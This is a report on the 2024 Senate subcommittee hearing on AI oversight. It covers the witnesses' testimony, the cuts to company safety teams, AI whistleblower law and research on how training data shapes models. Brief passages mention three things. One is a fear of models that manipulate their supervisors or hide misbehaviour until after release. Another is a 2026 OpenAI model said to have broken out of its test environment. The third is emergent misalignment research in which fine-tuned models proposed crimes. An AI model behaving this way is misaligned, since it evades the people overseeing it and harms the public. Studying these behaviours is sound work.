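# Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris at the 2024 Senate Hearing "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives"

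## The hearing and its witnesses

"Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" was a hearing of the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. It took place on September 17, 2024, in the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, presided. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Four people testified. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google, and the researcher David Evan Harris had done so at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both told the senators that companies do too little of this work when no law requires it. The other two witnesses, Helen Toner and William Saunders, came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

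This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in the Congress that began in January 2023, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, an IBM executive, and New York University professor Gary Marcus testified at the first, in May 2023. Microsoft president Brad Smith and the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that September.

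Hawley explained the change of witnesses in his opening remarks, which appear in full in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published the next day. He said that executives had given the subcommittee rosy predictions and "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". People who had worked inside the companies, he said, could help test those predictions. Blumenthal recalled Altman's private assurance that safeguards and "red teams", staff who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, would prevent the dangers. He also feared that Congress would do too little, too late, as it had with social media.

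The four witnesses were insiders in different senses. Saunders had resigned over concerns about safety, which Blumenthal said during the questioning was why all four had left AI companies. But Google had dismissed Mitchell, Harris gave the senators no reason for leaving Meta, and Toner had sat on OpenAI's board but had never been on its staff. Mitchell left Google in February 2021. The release of ChatGPT set off a race among the large companies 21 months later, so her first-hand evidence about Google comes from a calmer period than the one the senators were worried about.

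### Four careers

Mitchell holds a doctorate in natural language generation, the automatic production of text. At Microsoft she helped build software that describes scenes from a phone's camera for blind people. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, traced her turn towards ethics to one incident in 2015. She gave her system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an English oil depot, which had injured dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. It did so because its training data (the text, images or other material from which a model learns) was skewed towards cheerful remarks. She joined Google in 2016, founded a team there called Ethical AI, and hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. Such a group, usually called a responsible AI or ethics team, consists of company staff who study and try to reduce the harm that AI systems may do to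 people.

Gebru left Google in late 2020 after a conflict with managers over a research paper; she said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Mitchell publicly criticised the company. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported her account that she had also used software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, after which Google locked her out of its network. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, voiced concern that the lockout was retaliation. Google dismissed her five weeks after the lockout, on February 19, 2021. Its statement, published in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), cited several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents" and of colleagues' private data. The reports from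 that day do not establish what conduct Google was punishing.

Mitchell mentioned none of this to the senators, in writing or aloud. The committee listed her as a former Google scientist, but by 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these models have open weights, so anyone can download their learned parameters, run the models and alter them. She testified in a personal capacity, so her views did not commit her employer, but she was paid by an AI company with a stake in how Congress treats open models.

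Harris, a social scientist, worked at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on its Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, neither of which still existed by the time he testified. CITRIS's *David Evan Harris*, a profile from a University of California research institute, says he managed researchers working on subjects that ranged from election integrity and hate speech to the fairness of AI systems. He holds a master's degree in sociology from the University of São Paulo, and spent the ten years before Facebook at the Institute for the Future, a research organisation. After Meta he taught AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, and became senior policy advisor to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a civil society group. He was therefore an advocate as well as a former employee, and had helped the group write two state bills on election deepfakes (realistic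 fake images, audio or video of real people or events). Both bills were awaiting the governor's signature on the day of the hearing.

Toner helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 and sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that this experience taught her that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line". Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, researching how people can understand and control AI systems. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) wrote that he resigned in February 2024 because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves.

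### The framework on the table

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted the witnesses' opinion of their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. They had announced it on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. The framework outlined principles but contained no legislative text. Blumenthal hoped at the time to have legislation by the end of that year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, he told the witnesses that the text would be available "very, very shortly".

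The document from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal begins by proposing a licensing system. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing their data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing it.

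On transparency, developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the access they need to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or disclose their origin by other technical means. Harris calls such markers provenance data, meaning labels, watermarks or metadata that show where content came from and whether AI made it. A public database would list models and serious incidents.

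Under the framework, companies would be liable if their AI systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. The oversight body could take action against them, and injured people could sue. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. The rest of the framework covered export controls on advanced models and hardware, a right to human review of consequential automated decisions, and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

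Blumenthal thanked the panel for supporting these principles, but the four witnesses had supported them to different degrees. Harris endorsed almost all of the framework and named liability and mandatory provenance data as its essential parts. Saunders singled out the oversight body and the transparency rules. Toner praised the senators' work, but her own list of six measures includes licences for auditors and not for AI developers. Mitchell never mentioned the framework, although her requests for documentation and disclosure overlap with its transparency section. The framework never became law in this form. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a later bill by the same two senators that covers only the most advanced models.

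### What the witnesses wrote and what they said

The testimony consists of written statements, short speeches and answers to questions, and a claim's reliability depends partly on which of these it comes from. The witnesses prepared the written statements in advance. Mitchell's is 20 pages long, with footnotes and an appendix on common misunderstandings about AI. Harris's has about three pages of his own argument, followed by ten appendices that include press articles and research reports by other people. The witnesses took an oath and then delivered shortened versions of their statements as speeches.

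Seven senators, four Democrats and three Republicans, questioned the witnesses in timed rounds. The witnesses answered without a prepared text, and during these rounds they told most of their stories about working at the companies, including some they had only heard from others. These answers are the hardest part of the hearing to check. Their wording is also less certain, because the transcript contains mishearings. For example, Harris wrote "automated sextortion schemes", but the transcript of his speech has "automated sex schemes". Summaries add errors too. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone in the room, credits Harris with a comparison to credit card rules that Hendrix attributes to Toner.

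Mitchell's written statement focused on four gaps in how the industry develops AI. The first is that researchers have no mature method for working out how the data that goes into a model affects its output. The second is a lack of measurement. Developers seldom examine their data closely, and she wanted them to test systems with disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group or setting instead of as one average. The third is a lack of due diligence, her term for research into foreseeable harms before a company builds or releases a system. The fourth is a lack of transparency, which she wanted throughout the life of a system, including after release. Mitchell wrote that neither the industry nor academia had closed the first three gaps unprompted. She asked the government to fund research and to require documentation and disclosure by law. At Google, she had tried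 to make documentation attractive to developers with the model card, a short document stating a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance, including for different groups of people.

Harris made three points to the senators. The first was that voluntary self-regulation does not work, because when one company holds back, a less responsible one takes its place. His example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show fewer viral videos, which he said opened the market to TikTok. He was equally sceptical of public commitments that no law obliges companies to keep, such as those that leading AI developers made at the White House in July 2023. His second point was that Congress already had most of the answers, in the framework and in its members' bills. The third was that it was not too late to act. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024), he argued that harms such as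 real-time deepfakes and hundreds of thousands of chatbots spreading malicious views were still to come. Mitchell wanted to change how developers work, largely by making them produce evidence, while Harris, who had watched lobbyists at work in California, was more concerned with whether the law would leave companies any choice.

### Present harms and artificial general intelligence

The panel divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. Toner said insiders and the public disagreed more about AGI than about any other subject. She said outsiders tended to take it for science fiction or marketing, while many scientists at the leading companies thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She conceded that experts disagree about the definition, but thought this mattered little for policy, given the money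 and talent going into building AGI. Saunders considered AGI plausible in as little as three years. Near the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about that time at 10% or more. He didn't explain how he reached that figure, but said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

Press coverage reflected their emphasis. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* opened with the threat of human-level AI and gave Mitchell a single sentence.

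Mitchell doubted that human-level intelligence made sense as a goal. As a specialist in evaluation, she told Blumenthal, she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have it. A system can do well on many tasks that matter to people, and researchers can measure that, but she thought it a mistake to bundle the tasks together and call the result human-like. She suggested building models for specific tasks instead, since developers could analyse and control them better. She was blunter in an appendix to her written statement, where she called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of not being clear. Harris declined to take a side. He had attended conferences run by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and as a sociologist he had found it hard to decide where he stood. When the talk there turned to policy,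 however, he found almost no disagreement. Liability, licensing, registration and provenance data would serve those researchers' purposes as well as his own.

Toner wrote that her proposals would help with the harms of both existing and future systems, and Mitchell wrote that the solutions to current harms and to existential risk are "largely the same". All four witnesses wanted more transparency, and Mitchell, Toner and Saunders also asked for stronger whistleblower protection, the law that forbids employers to punish workers for reporting specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The witnesses agreed less on the reasons. Mitchell expected catastrophic behaviour mainly where the training data contains something similar, so that careful study of the data would give warning, though she acknowledged that researchers dispute whether models can go beyond their data. Saunders feared systems that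 find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, or that hide misbehaviour until after release. An inventory of training data might not reveal such behaviour, and he hoped that outside testing would, both before and after a system goes into use.

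## Careers, team cuts and whistleblowing inside AI companies

Employees usually learn of a risk before regulators or outside testers do. Whether anyone acts on it depends on whether the company rewards employees for looking, whether it keeps their team, and whether the law protects them if they report the risk to someone else. The witnesses described failures in all three areas, though their evidence is stronger for some than for others.

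### Promotion and the harm that never happened

Blumenthal asked whether promotions and bonuses at AI companies rewarded safety or speed. Mitchell replied that promotion is hard to get for safety work because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist", as Hendrix records. Someone who tries to prevent a harm cannot prove that it would otherwise have happened. Mitchell thought that safety staff therefore rise more slowly than their peers, and that fewer of them reach leadership posts where they could set norms for everyone else. In her written statement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she added that promotions and raises at Google pushed workers to launch as much as possible, and that she therefore designed model cards as something staff could launch.

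Harris answered that early in his time at Facebook, he told a friend of a friend he had joined the Civic Integrity team, which worked on election interference and similar abuse. The person said the work sounded interesting, but they never joined teams like that because "you can never show impact" in a performance review. The best result such a team could hope for was that nothing happened. Harris had also heard of staff whose managers asked them to show they had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. These stories are second-hand, but they match what Mitchell described at a different company.

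It is hard to prove that safety work prevents scandals, as an invented example shows. Suppose a product launch has a 10% chance of causing a scandal, and safety work cuts this to 2%. Without the work, 90 launches in 100 would pass quietly, and with it 98 would. The work prevents eight scandals out of ten, yet a manager learns almost nothing from one quiet launch. A manager who starts out thinking it equally likely that the work is this effective or has no effect should be only about 52% confident that it works after one quiet launch, and about 70% confident after ten in a row. Most performance reviews happen before a team has had ten launches. A scandal, by contrast, is visible at once, and 2 launches in 100 will still cause one however well the team does its job.

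Interviews with other ethics staff support the two witnesses' accounts. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) found that these workers struggled to get their work prioritised in companies organised around product launches, and to express it in the metrics those companies reward. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues and knowledge they relied on. People who raised ethical problems took on personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. The study is a few years old, and neither it nor the witnesses measured how many promotions safety staff miss.

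Saunders said that OpenAI often told customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do, and that it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that might slow its researchers down. Mitchell said that companies benefit from having ethics teams because they can tell senators the teams exist, but that they usually exclude those teams when making critical decisions about the technology.

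### What became of the teams

Harris's two teams at Meta were gone by 2024, but the company broke them up in different circumstances and did not simply dismiss the staff. Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and spread its people across other teams. It said this would carry their work into more of the company. But Frances Haugen, a former member who became a whistleblower, recalled on television in 2021 that Facebook thought it no longer needed the team because the election had passed without riots. If she was right, managers took the lack of riots as evidence that prevention was unnecessary, the same mistake as in the example above.

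Meta split up the Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible development and that the move would bring the staff closer to the products. Meta may be right, since an ethics specialist inside a product group can influence a design earlier, but that specialist now reports to the people who want to launch the product.

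Google kept its Ethical AI team after dismissing Mitchell. In February 2021 it placed the team in a new responsible AI organisation under Marian Croak, a vice president, and several of the team's researchers left over the following year. A separate Google group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed AI products before release. In December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, Google's top lawyer told staff that the company was going ahead with a chatbot and that they should speed up approvals through a "green lane", according to a New York Times article that Harris attached to his testimony. In the same article, Responsible Innovation's director recalled a compromise under which Google would limit the rollout and call the chatbot an experiment. Google split up Responsible Innovation in January 2024 and moved much of it into trust and safety, where staff write and enforce rules against abuse.

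OpenAI's Superalignment team was the shortest-lived. OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work out how people could control systems more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work into its wider research. Saunders, who had worked on the team, told the senators that its leaders and many key researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and described the move as routine reorganisation.

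Harris claimed more broadly that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in two years. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris cited *Big Tech Backslide*, a 2023 report by the advocacy group Free Press. It counted 17 policies against abuse and misinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had weakened or dropped, and roughly 40,000 layoffs across all departments, not just safety.

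Harris said that Elon Musk had reportedly let go of 81% of Twitter's staff, a figure that covers the whole company. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator published figures it had obtained from Twitter, by then called X, on trust and safety staff. Their number had fallen by 30% worldwide after Musk's purchase, and the number of engineers among them by 80%. Safety staffing did fall, as Harris suggested, but the 81% figure overstates the overall loss.

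Harris volunteered one exception, TikTok, which he said was hiring many of the people other companies had let go. But in October 2024, a month after the hearing, TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in Malaysia, many of them in content moderation, and in 2025 it announced further moderation cuts in London and Berlin. It said automated systems now did more of the work. Headcount is therefore an imperfect measure of safety, though a company that replaces moderators with software still needs people to check what the software misses.

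Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of advanced AI, by contrast, reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Harris's evidence was mainly about social media platforms, whose trust and safety staff police what users post, so it is a poor guide to the number of researchers studying the dangers of new models. Those researchers can still lose influence while their numbers grow, and Saunders complained more about influence and resources than about headcount.

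### Four obstacles to speaking out

If managers ignore a worker's warning, the worker's remaining option is to take it outside the team or the company. When Blumenthal asked the panel about whistleblowing, Saunders, Mitchell and Toner each answered. Harris did not discuss whistleblowing then or in his written argument.

Whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but much risky conduct is legal. Toner pointed out that the United States has few rules for AI, so an employee may see something alarming that breaks none of them. She imagined such an employee trying to guess whether the problem was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report violations of securities law. She said the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".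 Saunders asked for protection that covers a suspected risk to society as well as a suspected crime.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes gaps in whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

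Exit agreements were a further obstacle. Saunders said that when he resigned, OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and anyone who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. His former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and Sayidali and colleagues estimated that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, which is pay that an employee has already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024, before the hearing, because of pressure from the press rather than an order from a court or regulator. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents.

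A month after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Saunders signed and attached to his testimony. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

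Mitchell was most pessimistic about retaliation. Most American workers are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. She wrote that this makes it "trivial" for a company to retaliate and claim another reason, and that existing protections are therefore virtually meaningless, as far as she could understand. This overstates the law, because a worker covered by a whistleblower statute can win if the evidence shows retaliation. But the evidence is often ambiguous. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders were similarly unsure of Google's motive for dismissing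 Mitchell.

Finally, workers may not know whom to call. Mitchell had tried to learn on her own when reporting a problem would count as whistleblowing and when it would break her confidentiality agreement, and found no help inside the company. She wanted an agency that workers could call with hypothetical questions, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation. Without such help, she said, it is "you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers. Saunders wanted a government contact who understood the technology and had some power to act.

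### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) with five colleagues from both parties. Three of them, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, had questioned the witnesses at the September 2024 hearing. The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

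An AI violation could be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition covers conduct that is dangerous but legal, which Toner had raised. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. Saunders had described such a lapse at OpenAI, saying that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed access controls and taken GPT-4. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the danger or lapse existed, even if that belief proved wrong.

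The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement or Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. A worker could complain of retaliation to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into private arbitration first.

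The bill addresses Mitchell's worry about motive by using the burden of proof from aviation law. A worker must show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, not the sole or main reason. This would help in ambiguous cases, though a dispute like the one at OpenAI would still depend on evidence that the company mostly holds. The bill does less about workers having no one to call for advice. It lists the officials to whom they may safely report, but it does not set up an office to advise them beforehand.

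The most detailed criticism comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who want Congress to pass the bill but object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to its wording about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that even a cosmetic response would give the company a defence. No other federal whistleblower law has this wording, so courts would need years to settle its meaning. The objection is a serious one, although the reasonable-belief test should soften it, since a worker could be wrong about the adequacy of the response and still be protected. There is also a case for the wording, because nearly every powerful model carries some danger, and a law aimed at neglect is narrower than one that covers every disagreement about risk. Still, a worker deciding whether to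 speak needs to know in advance whether the law would protect the report.

Gitau and colleagues also found people and losses that the bill misses. Outside evaluators often test a model under a partnership between their own organisation and the developer. They are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors, so the bill might not protect them if the developer retaliated. The bill also does not cover reports of breaches of state AI law or disclosures to the press or public. Its remedies do not mention equity, which can be worth far more than salary to a senior researcher, and the law on unvested equity is unsettled. To deter large companies, Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

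The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some support to their concern about coverage. The act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Grassley and another lawmaker who helped write it later complained that the Labor Department had read it so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed. Many failed because the worker was employed by a public company's private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to address this.

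S. 1792 has made little progress as a standalone bill. It was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 5, 2026. Twenty-two groups have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had passed the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI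 Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

### California and the European Union

California moved faster, and SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger that arises from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the harms that Mitchell and Harris described, such as discrimination or sexual deepfakes, would not meet that threshold. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, so reporting a false safety disclosure can qualify even without a catastrophic risk.

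SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened other safeguards that critics had sought. However, SB 53 goes further than S. 1792 in specifying whom employees can tell. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the company's response.

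The European Union already had a general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, and since August 2, 2026 its protections have applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. They cover contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If a worker suffers harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Workers can also go public in limited circumstances, for example when earlier reports have not led to adequate action. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports, similar to the contact point Saunders wanted.

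The directive protects people who report breaches of law, which looks like the limitation Toner criticised. That limitation matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee who reports it can be protected without a special clause for conduct that is dangerous but legal.

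## Mitchell's case for documentation and transparency

Mitchell asked for documentation because she thought developers could not explain why their models behave as they do. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked her to explain simply why it matters that no mature science links a model's training data to its output. In the answer Hendrix records, she compared training data to ingredients and training to cooking. A baker knows that more egg makes a cake puffier, she said, but developers have no recipes and little understanding of what each ingredient does.

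Mitchell thought researchers agreed that a model can imitate what is in its training data, such as instructions for hacking, but disagreed about whether it can go further. She wanted them to alter the data under controlled conditions, observe how the model changes, and repeat the test as models grow. These experiments are called ablation studies, an old method she thought the field had nearly forgotten in its pursuit of quantity.

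She had also invented ways of finding problematic content in datasets, but told the senators that this work "falls on deaf ears". The law can be an obstacle too, since searching a dataset for images of child abuse may itself be illegal. She suggested that the government help Common Crawl, which collects much of the industry's data from the web, analyse material before releasing it.

### What experiments on training data have found

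Within a year of the hearing, researchers had run experiments that test how well training data predicts a model's behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model lacks knowledge that its developers leave out of its training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full collection, and for others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8% to 9% of the collection. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored about half of them.

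The filtered models did little better than guessing on the harder of two biology tests, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning it, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This is good evidence for Mitchell's case, because the models still largely lacked the material that developers had left out of their original training data.

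Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still use an answer contained in a passage supplied with the question, as a model with a search tool could. Another result shows that the field is far from having reliable methods. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training data, expecting the model to know even less, but its scores often went up. They suspected that the documents had made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit quirks in the tests.

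Research on emergent misalignment poses more of a problem for her argument. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested each copy with 44 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour.

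Models trained on correct answers stayed well behaved, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. One model, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. An accurate inventory of its fine-tuning data would have listed the car advice, but few readers would have predicted from it that the model would suggest crimes.

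Mitchell's claim is partly consistent with this result. Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found patterns that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening the most important pattern, which they called a toxic persona, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. They suspected that such patterns form during pre-training, the first and largest phase, when a model learns from a vast body of text. If so, the characters were already in the data, and Mitchell was right that the model could imitate them. But developers also need to predict what will bring these characters out, and they could not have predicted from her rule that car advice would do so.

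O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because a filter can remove scientific knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Mitchell's claim therefore seems to hold better for a model's knowledge than for its behavioral tendencies.

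The science she asked for has since made some progress. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. They estimated how much each example had contributed, then retrained the model without a fifth of them. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate, removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, because the remaining examples were more influential on average. This is the kind of ablation study Mitchell had in mind. But the most influential examples differed from one model to another, so a selection based on one model transfers only partly to others.

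The rest of the training mixture also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on narrow sets of bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers, and the paper concluded that the chat data had suppressed the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly predicted a model's answers after narrow training from its internal activity beforehand. Mitchell's science therefore needs a list of ingredients, but developers also have to study the model they are adding data to and test the result.

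### "Emergent" and "general purpose"

Mitchell's confidence in data made her suspicious of the word "emergent". In the appendix to her statement, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, she wrote that AI researchers do not agree that any behaviour is emergent. In her view, the media and companies had misled the public into believing that a system could translate English into Bengali without having been trained on any Bengali. Google had claimed only that its PaLM model was never trained on paired sentences in the two languages. She doubted even that, because developers seldom know their data well enough to say.

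Emergent misalignment weakens the claim that developers can foresee a model's behaviour by reading its training data. It doesn't settle this dispute, because "emergent" there describes broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training, and the model's earlier data may have contained similar behaviour.

Mitchell also objected to the term "general purpose". She argued that nobody trains a system for everything. Developers collect huge amounts of data in which many tasks happen to appear, and calling the result general only means that they have not said which tasks. Her scepticism has proved a poor guide to how useful such systems would become. Saunders told the same hearing that OpenAI's latest model had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completes,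 half the time, tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Developers did not have to build a separate model for each such task, which is the approach she would have preferred.

Mitchell's complaint about vagueness still has merit. A model's success at long software tasks is little evidence of how it will handle a hospital's patients, and no one can test a model for an unspecified use.

### Documents for each stage

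Mitchell's remedy starts with due diligence before a model is built. Developers would review earlier research and use what they learn about likely harms to decide whether to build the system at all. Her example was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that she wrote with Gebru and others. The paper was at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google.

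Mitchell made a chart to help people who are less skilled at foresight. The chart pairs groups of people with contexts of use, and developers and auditors fill in a cell for each combination. The groups are users and people affected by the system, each divided into those the developers intended and those they did not. Unintended users include malicious actors and people the developers forgot, and those affected include people whose data trained the system. Contexts are intended, unintended or out of scope (where the system will not work).

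For a hypothetical system that detects cancer in hospital scans, the intended users are radiologists, and the people it is meant to affect are their patients. An insurer that runs it on old scans to set premiums is an unintended user in an unintended context. Scans from a type of machine missing from the training data may be out of scope. Once the developers have written this down, they can forbid the insurer's use in the licence and tell hospitals which machines to avoid. But they can list only what they think of. A team building a car repair assistant might fill in every cell of the chart without foreseeing the bank robbery.

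Documents then accompany four phases of development. For data preparation, a datasheet or dataset card describes what the dataset contains and whether the people behind the material consented to its use or licensed it. For training, a model card covers the model, and a system card covers the complete product, including the software around the model. Evaluation adds test results for different groups and contexts and social impact assessments that draw on red-teaming. At deployment, ordinary readers should be able to learn from the cards where the system is and isn't suitable, and Mitchell wanted disclosure to continue after release. She also warned senators that a company may claim to be open about its "training data" when it has described only the fine-tuning data, a small part of the whole.

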